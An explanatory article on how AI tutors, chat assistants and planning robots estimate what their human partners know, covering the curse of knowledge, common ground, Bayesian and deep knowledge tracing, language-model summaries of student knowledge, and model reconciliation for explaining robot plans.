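# How AI Systems Model What Their Human Partners Know, and Where That Modelling Fails

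## What it takes to estimate another person's knowledge

A computer system that teaches, advises or works alongside a person has to estimate what that person already knows. A tutoring program needs the estimate to choose the next exercise, a robot needs it to decide which parts of a plan to explain, and a chat assistant needs it to pitch an answer at the right level. The facts and skills a person has at a given moment are their knowledge state. A system cannot observe this state directly, so, like a human teacher, it has to infer it from what the person says and does and from general expectations about similar people. The resulting representation of the person, including what they know and can do, is called a partner model. Psycholinguists also use the term for the models people form of each other. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) defines a partner model as a mental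 representation of the person one is communicating with.

Suppose someone's printer keeps dropping off the home network, and they ask a chat assistant for help. The assistant replies, correctly, that two devices are using the same network address and that the fix is to reserve an address for the printer in the router's settings. The person has no idea how to do this but types "ok, thanks" to be polite. The assistant takes this to mean the advice was clear and moves on to software updates.

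The person could have any of three kinds of gap. They may not know that the router's password is on a label underneath it. This is a knowledge gap, a difference in what two agents know or have observed. Or they may have all the relevant facts (the printer fails every evening, the games console comes on every evening, two devices cannot share an address) but not put them together. This is a capability gap, a difference in what two agents can work out or do with the same information. Or they may have no concept of a network address, which is a conceptual gap, and then "reserve an address" means nothing to them.

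The polite reply looks the same for all three gaps, but each needs a different remedy. One sentence about the label closes the knowledge gap. Someone with a capability gap gains little from hearing the facts again and needs the steps worked through. Someone with a conceptual gap has to learn the missing concept before the facts can help, because stating the facts requires using that concept.

Estimating what a novice knows is hard even for an expert who knows everything the novice does. The expert only has to leave out the extra knowledge, but people are rather bad at this.

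### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of a better-informed agent to overestimate what a less-informed one knows. Teachers who correctly predict what their students will know can fit their lessons to them, but a person's own knowledge biases such predictions (Tullis and Feder, 2022). The best early measurement comes from economics. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested an assumption common in theories of markets where one side knows more than the other, that the better-informed side can accurately anticipate the less-informed side's judgments.

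In one experiment, 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real but little-known companies. The reports covered earnings up to 1979, and the students forecast each company's earnings per share for 1980, earning a dollar for every forecast that came within 10 percent. Two months later, other Wharton students, in two groups of nine, received the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in. These students traded assets whose payout equalled the forecasters' average prediction. The true 1980 figure was therefore useless to a trader, who had to estimate what people without it had predicted.

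Prices settled between the forecasters' average prediction and the true figure. The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this could happen. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and should matter less in 1980. A trader who knows the 1980 figure notices this remark because it explains nearly the whole difference, and assumes that any careful reader would have made the same correction. A forecaster who didn't know that figure had no particular reason to single out the remark.

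Camerer and colleagues put the bias into a formula. They write I₀ for the forecasters' information and I₁ for the traders', which contains all of I₀ plus the 1980 figure. Probability theory has a rule for such cases, the law of iterated expectations. Someone who holds I₁ and estimates the forecast of someone who holds only I₀ should arrive at exactly the forecast that I₀ supports, as if the extra information did not exist. The model of what people actually do is a weighted average:

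estimate = (1 − w) × partner's belief + w × own belief

Projection means estimating another person's knowledge or choices by starting from one's own. The estimate can be written as a weighted average, with weight w on the estimator's own belief and 1 − w on the other person's actual belief. When w is 0, the estimate is unbiased, and when w is 1, the estimator assumes everyone else knows what the estimator knows. Suppose a technician is 95 percent sure that a router is at fault, while the owner, who has seen less, would put it at 40 percent. If w is 0.3, the technician's estimate of the owner's belief is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.565. Although the owner thinks the router is probably fine, the technician thinks the owner already suspects it, and so may well skip the explanation.

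An experimenter who knows all three beliefs can solve the formula for the bias: w = (0.565 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.3. Camerer and colleagues measured each participant's bias this way. Nobody can do this during a conversation, because the partner's belief is what they are trying to estimate.

The theory also treats the partner as a perfect reasoner with fewer facts, because it defines the "partner's belief" as the best forecast that I₀ allows. It therefore can't represent a capability gap. (The experiment handled this by using the forecasters' actual average, reasoning errors included.) A conceptual gap fits even less well. Someone who has never heard of network addresses assigns no probability to an address conflict, so the theory has no number to use as their belief.

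Incentives and practice did not cure the bias. Camerer and colleagues asked 32 business students at the University of Chicago, who also knew the true earnings, to guess the forecasters' average, and paid them a dollar for each guess within 10 percent. The 13 students who learned the right answer after every guess did no better than the others. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which may be how the correction spread.

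In a comparison described in a footnote, another 31 Chicago students guessed the forecasters' average without seeing the 1980 figure, and their guesses showed no systematic bias. The other students' bias therefore came from seeing the figure, not from a general inability to predict other people's forecasts.

A more famous demonstration is the tapping game in *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions* (Newton, 1990), a Stanford doctoral dissertation in psychology. One person tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and another tried to name it. The figures in circulation are second-hand. According to a retelling in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, tappers chose from 25 songs, and listeners named three of the 120 tapped, or 2.5 percent. The tappers had expected listeners to name more. A tapper hears the melody in their head while tapping and has to imagine the taps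 without it, which is harder than remembering that the listener has not been told the title.

Psychologists have offered two explanations for such errors, and both may be right. People may fail to suppress an answer they already know, or they may mistake their own familiarity with a subject for a sign that it is widely known.

### False beliefs, and how large the bias is

Developmental psychologists study the same difficulty through theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and predict behaviour from them. In the usual test, a child has to predict what someone with a false belief will do. The child watches a character put a toy in one place and leave, and then sees somebody else move it. When asked where the character will look for the toy, young children often point to where it really is.

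Birch and Bloom (2003), in *Children Are Cursed*, proposed that the curse of knowledge explains part of this failure. They asked three- to five-year-olds to judge what another person would know. The bias was greater in younger children and appeared only when the child knew more than the other person. The weighted average doesn't predict this asymmetry if w is a fixed weight on one's own belief, because ignorant children would then also underestimate what a knowledgeable partner knows. The curse of knowledge affects only the better-informed person, whereas projection in the broad sense can also affect the less-informed one.

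If that explanation holds, a child may score low on a false-belief test either because they don't grasp that beliefs can be false, or because they grasp this but fail to set aside the answer they already know. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) argue that differences in how well children overcome the curse of knowledge could likewise explain the reported links between false-belief scores and children's social lives.

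Adults pass the standard false-belief tests, but their own knowledge can still distort their understanding of what someone else believes (Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff, 2013). In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) tested for this distortion by asking participants for probabilities instead of a single answer. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves it to another container, then rearranges all four containers so that a red one is where the blue one was. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Some had read that the violin was now in the red container, some that it was in a purple one elsewhere in the room, and some only that Denise had moved it.

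Vicki has no way of knowing any of this, so participants' answers should be the same in every version. Those who knew the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there first at 34 percent, compared with 23 percent among those who did not know where it was. For the blue container, the sensible answer, the figures were 59 and 71 percent. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that private knowledge affects people's predictions when it points to something the other person might plausibly do anyway.

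The result has only partly held up. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven times with a total of 3,074 participants, where the original had about 50 in each condition. Across the seven experiments, the effect measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, was 0.20, compared with the 0.469 implied by the original numbers. A study of the original size would have had roughly a one in six chance of detecting an effect that small. In the largest of the seven experiments, participants who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 22 percent, compared with 17 percent among those who did not know.

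Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the task measures what it seems to. In two of their experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container gave higher estimates for the red one than people who did not know where it was. Projecting their own knowledge cannot explain this. The difference was significant in only one of the two experiments, but it is still a problem for a test of egocentric bias.

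Adults show the bias, but its size depends heavily on the task. It was substantial in the earnings experiments, though these had only a few dozen participants, and faint in the violin task, which had thousands. A value of w estimated in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

### How people adjust to a partner

People must do more than project their own knowledge onto others, because they fit what they say to particular listeners. In *Audience design in meaning and reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) call this audience design. For example, a speaker can point at an empty chair and say "That woman is named Veronica" to a listener who also saw the woman sitting there a moment ago, but the remark would baffle anyone else.

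In such cases the speaker relies on common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation know and take each other to know. Two flatmates may each know the router's password, but if neither realises that the other knows it, the password is not common ground and neither can safely say "just log in". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced the technical notion in 1978. In the chapter *Common Ground* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark describes it as, in effect, the sum of two people's mutual, common or joint knowledge, beliefs and suppositions.

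Common ground is a property of a group rather than an individual. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes people who have been through certain events together from people who only belong to the same cultural community, such as dentists or French Canadians. A speaker can estimate what a friend knows by remembering what they did together last week, but with a stranger the speaker has to guess which communities the stranger belongs to and what members of those communities generally know.

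Isaacs and Clark (1987) studied such guesses in conversations about New York City between experts and novices. Wu and Cai report that people in the study who were describing postcards of New York scenes used bare place names when they believed the listener was a fellow New Yorker, and gave fuller descriptions when they didn't. Projection predicts instead that New Yorkers would assume everybody knew the city and use bare place names with every listener.

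The listener also helps the speaker. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), a speaker offers a description, and the two people repair, expand or replace it until both accept it, keeping their joint effort as low as they can. Moves that build or check common ground, such as clarifying questions, are called grounding acts, and researchers can count them in chat logs as well as in laboratory conversations. Once partners have agreed on a description, they can refer to the same thing again in far fewer words. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure the first time, 11 words and two turns by the third trial, and four words by the sixth.

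These findings suggest that a speaker starts from a stereotype of the listener's community and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose a New Yorker gives a stranger a 30 percent chance of knowing the city, and the stranger then volunteers the name of a building. Suppose also that people who know the city do this in 60 percent of such conversations, and others in 5 percent. By Bayes's rule, the chance rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035), or about 84 percent. If the New Yorker had started from 10 percent, perhaps because of the stranger's accent, the same remark would have raised the estimate only to 57 percent, which shows how a poor stereotype can still distort an estimate after a good deal of evidence.

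The studies that Wu and Cai review cover both how a speaker is labelled and how the speaker behaves. Labels alone can shift a listener's expectations. People told to "pick up the tall cup" normally look sooner at a tall cup when a short one stands nearby, because they assume that the speaker said "tall" for a reason. Listeners no longer drew this inference when Grodner and Sedivy (2011) introduced the speaker as having an impairment that affects language and also had the speaker mislabel objects. Gardner and colleagues (2021) gave listeners no description of the speaker, who merely described things badly, and the inference again disappeared, so a partner's behaviour can be enough without a label.

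Conversation helps where feedback in the earnings experiment did not, probably because a listener who looks blank or asks which building corrects the estimate the speaker is using at that moment. The Chicago students learned how far off they had been about one company and then had to guess about another. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also point to evidence that adults use information about other people's beliefs quickly, particularly in interactive conversation. A speaker loses this advantage when a partner says "ok, thanks" whether or not they have understood.

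### Three ways to get it wrong

The curse of knowledge leads people to overestimate what a partner knows, so the printer's owner receives an instruction they cannot use. Camerer and colleagues expect the same error to distort market prices. For example, a wine expert who assumes that customers can taste what the expert can will charge too much for good bottles and too little for poor ones. The researchers add that the error can also be beneficial, since a seller who imagines that buyers can see a product's hidden defects may lower the price to match.

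Underestimating a partner usually begins with a stereotype. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Lev-Ari (2015) in which listeners clicked on pictures as a speaker named them. After a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, the speaker said "click the ferry". In the local dialect "ferry" and "fairy" sound alike, and the display showed a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners clicked on the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native and had made typical grammatical errors earlier. The speaker had correctly named the ferry, but these listeners relied on the theme of the display instead. The more familiar result of underestimation is tedium, as when a network engineer has to sit through an explanation of what a router is. An observer's opinion of a partner's ability also affects what the observer infers the partner knows, so a low opinion can lead to a wrong estimate of the partner's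 knowledge.

An assistant can also predict a partner's mistake correctly but give the wrong reason for it. It might notice that the printer's owner has not reserved the address and conclude that the owner cannot follow instructions, when the owner only lacks the password on the label. The assistant would then explain the procedure again, more slowly, and still leave out the password.

People decide why a speaker left something out on thin evidence. Fairchild and colleagues (2020), whose work Wu and Cai also review, described a speaker who had looked in a refrigerator and said "there are bananas and apples" without mentioning the pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was not a native speaker, although the words and the contents of the refrigerator were the same. Perhaps the participants were reasonable, since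 a learner of English is more likely to lack the word "pear". But they based their explanation on the speaker's non-native status, not on anything the speaker did on that occasion, and it will be wrong for every fluent non-native speaker who simply did not bother to mention the pears.

Knowing how things turned out makes this error worse. Camerer and colleagues treat hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, as the curse of knowledge applied to an earlier, less-informed point of view. Someone reviewing a decision that went badly has information the decision-maker lacked and finds it hard to set aside, so the decision-maker's lack of information looks like poor judgment. Camerer and colleagues therefore expect employers to punish people who act on their behalf too heavily for bad outcomes, even when the decision was the best anyone could have made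 at the time.

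## A tutoring program that tracks each skill

A tutoring program is better placed to judge what its user knows than the assistant in the printer example, because it sets questions and marks the answers. The student has to answer them rather than just reply "ok, thanks". The answers are still ambiguous evidence, since a student may guess correctly without having a skill, or have the skill and make a careless mistake.

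Bayesian knowledge tracing handles this ambiguity by tracking the probability that the student has each skill. Albert Corbett and John Anderson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the method in the early 1990s, and it became the most widely used way of modelling students in adaptive teaching software. They built it for the ACT Programming Tutor, which teaches beginners to write short programs in languages such as Lisp. Corbett and Anderson (1992) explain in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* that the tutor contains several hundred programming rules, which let it solve each exercise step by step alongside the student.

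Each rule pairs a goal with an action. In algebra, a rule might be to divide both sides by a when the goal is to solve an equation of the form aX = b. When a student takes a step, the tutor checks whether any applicable rule would produce the same step. It counts a match as a correct use of that rule and flags anything else as an error.

### From an answer to an estimate

Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, give the calculation in full. It assumes that a student either has or hasn't learned a rule, and that nobody forgets a rule once they have learned it. Each rule has four parameters:

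- Initial knowledge, L₀, is the probability that the student knows the rule before the first exercise that calls for it.
- Learning, T, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at any one opportunity to use it.
- Slip, S, is the probability that a student who knows the rule makes a mistake anyway.
- Guess, G, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule gets the step right anyway.

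Let L be the current probability that the student knows the rule. Bayes's rule turns it into a new value, L′, in the light of the answer:

after a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The top of each fraction is the chance that the student knows the rule and gives this answer. The bottom is the total chance of the answer, whether or not the student knows the rule. The tutor then allows for the possibility that the student has just learned something from the attempt:

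new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose the probabilities for a skill are 0.4 for initial knowledge, 0.1 for learning, 0.1 for a slip and 0.2 for a guess. If the student answers correctly, L′ is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises this to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. If the student answers incorrectly, L′ is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077, and the learning step raises this to 0.169. The learning step raises the estimate even after a mistake because the model uses the same learning probability whether the answer was right or wrong.

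The tutor treats a rule as mastered when its probability reaches 0.95, and keeps setting exercises until every rule in a section is mastered. With these parameters, three correct answers in a row raise the estimate to 0.775, then 0.945, then 0.989. A student who starts with a mistake also needs three correct answers after it, so the mistake adds only one exercise.

The parameters come from the records of earlier students. An earlier version of the model used the same values for everyone and predicted average test results well, but it captured differences between students less well. *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (1994) therefore had the tutor adjust the values for each student based on how many errors they had made so far.

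### Predicting test scores

The estimates predicted students' performance inside the tutor fairly well. Corbett and Anderson compared predicted and actual accuracy at 203 steps of the required Lisp exercises, using data from 25 students, and found a correlation of 0.71. But students who needed more exercises to reach a probability of 0.95 tended to do worse on a quiz at the end, with a correlation of −0.44. The number of exercises shouldn't matter if a probability of 0.95 means the same thing for every student.

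Corbett and colleagues describe a later study from 1995 that used the model, with its individual adjustments, to predict test scores directly. Another 25 students worked through five sections of the Lisp course to mastery and took three tests along the way. The model predicted average scores of 94, 89 and 86 percent, and the students scored 88, 81 and 81 percent. Predictions for individuals were much weaker at first. The correlation between students' predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the first test, which was easy and produced little variation, then 0.36 on the second and 0.66 on the third.

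The tutoring itself seems to have helped. In this group, 56 percent of students reached an A grade (at least 90 percent correct), compared with 24 percent of 21 students who did only the 38 required exercises. But the first group also did 29 extra exercises on average, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of well-chosen practice from that of more practice.

By 2000 about 150 American schools were using the laboratory's mathematics tutors, which capped the number of problems in each section so that classes could finish the course even if some students hadn't mastered every skill. At the main Pittsburgh high school site, an average of 18 percent of students mastered every skill in a section before moving on.

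The model overestimated the students on all three tests in the 1995 study. Estimates like this can go wrong because the parameters are wrong or because the list of rules doesn't match what students learn. Researchers have found problems with both.

### Same averages, different knowledge

*Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) presents three hypothetical sets of values for the parameters. All three have a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05, but they differ in how much students know at the start and how often they guess. The set named after the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children reading aloud, has a very high guess rate because speech recognition often accepts a misread word.

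| Parameter set | Initial knowledge | Guess | Correct on first attempt | Know the skill by tenth attempt | Correct on first two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% | 83% | 51% |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 75% | 39% |
| Reading Tutor | 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 62% | 31% |

The last three columns follow from the parameters. All three sets predict practically the same share of correct answers at every attempt, yet they disagree about how many students know the skill. The disagreement has practical consequences, because a tutor uses the knowledge estimate to decide when to stop. Beck and Chang say that students need 24 practice opportunities to master the skill under the "Knowledge" set and 32 under the "Reading Tutor" set. (The printed parameters give about 22 and 30, which leaves the same difference of eight.)

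The reason lies in the formula for the average. If nobody looks at individual answers, the expected share of correct answers at attempt n is

(1 − S) − (1 − L₀)(1 − S − G)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

Initial knowledge and guessing appear only in the product (1 − L₀)(1 − S − G), which is about 0.42 for all three sets. A higher guessing rate can therefore exactly offset lower initial knowledge. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* also concludes that the model in this form effectively has three parameters rather than four.

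Beck and Chang concluded that performance data alone, even in large quantities, cannot determine the parameters. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different parameter values make identical predictions about everything one could observe. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, object that the three sets are not an example of this, and the last column of the table supports them. Under the "Knowledge" set nobody guesses, so a student who gets the first answer right must know the skill and will probably get the second right too. Under the "Reading Tutor" set a first success is mostly luck. A tutor records each student's answers in order, and with enough students one could use those sequences to distinguish the three sets, so the problem Beck and Chang describe arises only when fitting the average curve.

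*Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, 2024) notes that the standard fitting procedure can, among other faults, find several workable sets of parameters for the same data and produce values that make no sense. For example, if the guess rate is higher than 1 − S, students who lack the skill answer correctly more often than students who have it, and a correct answer lowers the estimate that a student has the skill.

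Beck and Chang found some odd results of this sort in their own data. They fitted the model to records of 360 children, most of them aged six to eight, who read about 1.95 million words to the Reading Tutor, and treated each of 3,532 different words as a skill. According to the ordinary fit, a child would need 302 encounters with "bought" to learn it, 5,306 with "Rome" and 22,313 with "twist". When they refitted the model with prior beliefs about plausible parameter values, for instance that most words are learned fairly slowly but not impossibly so, the estimates fell to 24, 16 and 15 encounters.

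The two versions predicted children's answers almost equally well. A common measure of this is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The version with priors scored 0.620 on new children, and the ordinary one scored 0.614. Someone who compared only their predictions would hardly notice that one of them implied a child must meet "twist" more than twenty thousand times.

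### The student as a subset of the expert

Better parameters don't help if the student has learned something that isn't on the tutor's list of rules. The ACT Programming Tutor uses an overlay model, which describes the student's knowledge as a subset of the expert's. Each entry is a rule the expert has, which the student either has or hasn't learned. An overlay can therefore represent a missing rule but not a misconception, because a misconception is a rule the expert doesn't have.

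Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The child correctly answers 21 to 58 − 37, but gives 25 for 52 − 37, where the right answer is 15. Anyone who knows the child's rule can predict every answer. Now suppose a tutor treats subtraction as a single skill, with the parameters from the worked example, and alternates between these two sorts of problem. Its estimate of the probability that the child knows subtraction goes from 0.4 to 0.775, then 0.371, 0.754 and 0.349, and keeps rising and falling. The model allows only for a child who knows subtraction and sometimes slips, or one who doesn't know it and sometimes guesses.

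If the tutor's designers made borrowing a separate skill, the tutor would find where the child goes wrong, but it would record only that the child can't borrow. More practice at borrowing may do little for a child who is confidently applying a different rule.

An overlay also involves projection, because the expert's rules are the only ones it can attribute to a student. If a student's step matches the expert's, the tutor credits the student with the expert's rule, however the student arrived at the step. Corbett and colleagues argue that the tutor overestimated test scores because some students had instead learned rules that worked only in the tutor. The tutor displayed its estimates on screen as bars, with a tick beside each mastered rule. A student could therefore learn the rule "use an operator that isn't ticked yet", which produces correct steps in the tutor but is useless in a test.

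Follow-up studies had considered two other explanations. Lower motivation in the test seemed unlikely, because students who fell short of the tutor's predictions spent longer on it than the more successful students. Forgetting didn't fit either, because the overestimate was unrelated to how long ago students had covered the material. The less factual knowledge students had of how Lisp's data and operators work, the more the tutor overestimated them (a correlation of −0.63).

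A related error comes from treating two rules as one. One lesson in the laboratory's algebra tutor asked students to calculate a projectile's height at two different times. For the first calculation, students had to work out what kind of question it was and recall the method. For the second, they could just repeat the method. When the researchers treated both calculations as one rule, they estimated its learning rate at 0.44. When they fitted the two separately, the rates were 0.22 for the first calculation and 0.94 for the repetition. Combining them had made students seem to learn the method twice as fast as they did.

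### Adding wrong rules

An obvious fix is to add wrong rules to the list. In the late 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton did this for school subtraction with a program called BUGGY. A program of this type compares a child's answers with those that each known wrong rule would produce. It can report that the child above takes the smaller digit from the larger, which a teacher can act on.

Most of the work has to be done by people, who must study children's mistakes, write a rule for each one and do it again for every new topic. Children can also combine wrong rules, and a list of 20 allows 190 different pairs, before counting larger combinations. Several rules may produce the same answer to a given problem, so the program needs carefully chosen problems to tell them apart, and it can't recognise a mistake that nobody has listed. Corbett and colleagues say that their Carnegie Mellon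 tutors generally don't try to diagnose misconceptions, and leave students as much room as possible to reason about the problem themselves.

Corbett and Bhatnagar, in *Student Modeling in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1997), found a compromise that took less work. They gave each rule a third state, in which the student has learned a non-ideal version that works in the tutor but not in the test. Short tests of factual knowledge helped the model estimate how likely this was. The overestimate disappeared, and predictions for individual students improved. In one study that Corbett and colleagues report, the correlation between predicted and actual scores on the third test rose from 0.57 to 0.81. However, students had to sit extra tests, and the third state shows only that something is wrong with a student's rule, not what that rule is.

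That was still enough to improve the teaching. Since weak factual knowledge seemed to be the cause, the researchers changed the tutor's feedback to explain more about data structures and operators. Students needed about as many exercises as before to reach mastery, but their average score on the relevant test rose from 86 to 96 percent.

### Leaving the representation to a neural network

Bayesian knowledge tracing also needs an expert to decide which skills each problem involves, as *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* (2024) points out. Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the separate skill probabilities with a neural network. The network reads a student's answers in order, updates a long list of numbers after each one, and uses the list to predict how the student will do on the next question. It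 can learn connections between skills that nobody specified, but no single number in the list shows whether the student knows how to borrow.

Piech and colleagues reported that their network predicted much better than the Bayesian method. A year later Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer extended Bayesian knowledge tracing to allow for forgetting, differences in ability and similarities between skills, and found that it then predicted about as well as the network. By their account, the older model had done worse because it was too rigid, not because the network had a deeper representation of knowledge.

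Deep knowledge tracing also did poorly in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), which tested it on the records of 623 students from Eedi, a mathematics data set. The method predicted 66 percent of answers correctly. Students got about 68 percent of the questions right, so predicting success every time would have done slightly better. Its AUC was 0.57, while a simple item response model, which gives each student one ability score, reached 0.62. The data set is small for a neural network, and a later network of the same general type did better, with 72 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.66.

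### Writing the knowledge state in words

Berthon and van der Schaar propose writing the knowledge state in ordinary language. Their Language Bottleneck Model consists of two language models. The first, the encoder, reads a student's questions and answers and writes a short summary of what the student knows. The second, the decoder, predicts from this summary alone whether the student will answer a new question correctly, so a vague or mistaken summary should lead to bad predictions.

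A summary can include a misconception that nobody listed beforehand, but the method does not track learning. It assumes that the student's knowledge stays constant during a test or tutoring session, so the researchers selected real records from single sittings with short gaps between questions.

They used two real datasets, Eedi and XES3G5M, and a synthetic set of 2,000 simulated students doing arithmetic. Each simulated student had mastered some operations, failed at others and might have systematic misconceptions, so they knew exactly what each student knew. The table compares some of the results with those of NeuralCDM, a neural network that gives each student a proficiency score for every skill. AUC was unavailable when GPT-5 made the predictions.

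| Method | Synthetic: accuracy | Eedi: accuracy | Eedi: AUC | XES3G5M (English): accuracy | XES3G5M (English): AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict a correct answer | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| NeuralCDM | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 writes and predicts | 0.87 | 0.68 | – | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5 writes, trained Gemma 3 12B predicts | – | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
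| Gemma 3 27B sees all answers, no summary | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Berthon and van der Schaar reasonably call the accuracy competitive, but on the real data none of the Language Bottleneck Models in the table does much better than predicting success every time, and on XES3G5M they do worse. AUC is more informative here because it ignores a model's general tendency to predict too many successes or failures. On Eedi, the version with a trained decoder has a higher AUC than all the conventional methods.

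The bottom row shows what is lost when the model predicts from a summary. Gemma 3 27B has poor accuracy when it reads the raw answers because it predicts far too many failures, but it ranks answers well, with an AUC of 0.76 on Eedi. When it has to write a summary and predict from that, its AUC falls to 0.67. The summary evidently leaves out information that helps with prediction.

Working out what a student believes from a page of marked answers is harder than predicting answers from a description of those beliefs, and it accounts for most of the lost accuracy on the synthetic data. When GPT-4o received a perfect description of each simulated student, it predicted 98 percent of the answers correctly. When it had to write the description itself from the student's answers, accuracy dropped to 81 percent. Berthon and van der Schaar also paired GPT-4o with four weaker models, letting each model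 in a pair write the description while the other predicted the answers. Every pair did better with GPT-4o as the writer, by between 2 and 10 percentage points. With the small Qwen2.5-7B model, accuracy was 76.5 percent when GPT-4o wrote the description and 66.6 percent when Qwen did.

Misconceptions are the hardest part of a student's knowledge to model. In one example, three language models each read 50 answers from a simulated student with four misconceptions. All three correctly identified the operations the student had mastered, but two missed every misconception and the third found only one. A trained encoder did better with another student, who had mastered everything except division but forgot to carry in addition and failed whenever a problem involved a 6 or a negative number. NeuralCDM could only report proficiency scores, such as 0.59 for addition and 0.23 for division. The encoder's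 summary mentioned the negative numbers and "multiplication by 6 or 7". It was wrong about the 7, and it missed the carrying error, saying that the student excelled at addition.

The researchers trained that encoder, a Gemma 3 12B model, by rewarding summaries that led to correct predictions on 20 unseen questions. Accuracy on students with three or more misconceptions rose from 74 to 82 percent, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4o. The summaries also became more accurate about which operations a student had mastered, but the share of misconceptions they identified did not change significantly. The reading data had a similar problem, since predictions could be good even when the account of what the child knew was poor. Rewarding the encoder for using the word "misconception" raised the proportion of summaries containing it from under 80 to over 95 percent, but this reward doesn't check whether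 the misconception is real.

A written summary does have the advantage that a teacher can correct it, unlike deep knowledge tracing's list of numbers. Berthon and van der Schaar simulated such a correction by removing every question about one operation from a student's record, then adding one sentence to the summary about how well the student had mastered that operation. Accuracy rose from 75 to 79 percent.

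## A robot that explains its plan to someone with a different map

The kind of tutoring program described above treats the student's knowledge as an incomplete copy of the expert's. Someone who works with a robot may also have false beliefs, for example because their floor plan was drawn before part of the building collapsed. Model reconciliation, a method for such cases, comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The robot stores its own model of the task and a model of what the human believes, and explains its plan by pointing out the differences that matter.

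Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, introduced the method as an alternative to what they call a soliloquy, in which a planner justifies its plan using only its own model. This may satisfy an engineer who knows the system thoroughly, but anyone else hears why the plan is right for a situation they don't believe they are in.

### Two models of one task

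A planning model lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it. An optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. Chakraborti and colleagues break each model down into small statements, such as "this corridor is clear" or "moving requires a tucked arm". The difference between two models is then the list of statements that appear in only one of them.

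Call the robot's model R, the human's model H, and the robot's plan π. The plan is optimal in R. It needs explaining if it is not optimal in H, because the person can then think of something better or doubts that the plan will work. An explanation is a set of corrections to H, each of which brings it into line with R. The explanation is complete if, in the corrected model H′,

cost of π in H′ = lowest cost of any plan in H′

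The robot can stop correcting the person's model once the person, planning with it, would find no plan better than π, even if the model still contains errors. The shortest explanation that achieves this is the minimally complete explanation.

Suppose a robot has to carry a medical kit through a damaged building while its commander waits outside. The commander's map shows three routes, which take 5, 6 and 8 minutes. Rubble has blocked the first two. The map also omits a locked door, which is on none of the three routes. The robot takes the 8-minute route, and the commander wonders why it is wasting three minutes. With three differences between the maps, the robot could say eight different things:

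| What the robot mentions | Best route on the commander's corrected map | Plan explained? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 minutes | No |
| First blockage | 6 minutes | No |
| Second blockage | 5 minutes | No |
| Door | 5 minutes | No |
| First blockage and door | 6 minutes | No |
| Second blockage and door | 5 minutes | No |
| Both blockages | 8 minutes | Yes |
| Both blockages and door | 8 minutes | Yes |

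The minimally complete explanation includes the two blockages and leaves out the door. The commander's map is still wrong about the door, but that doesn't affect which route is best.

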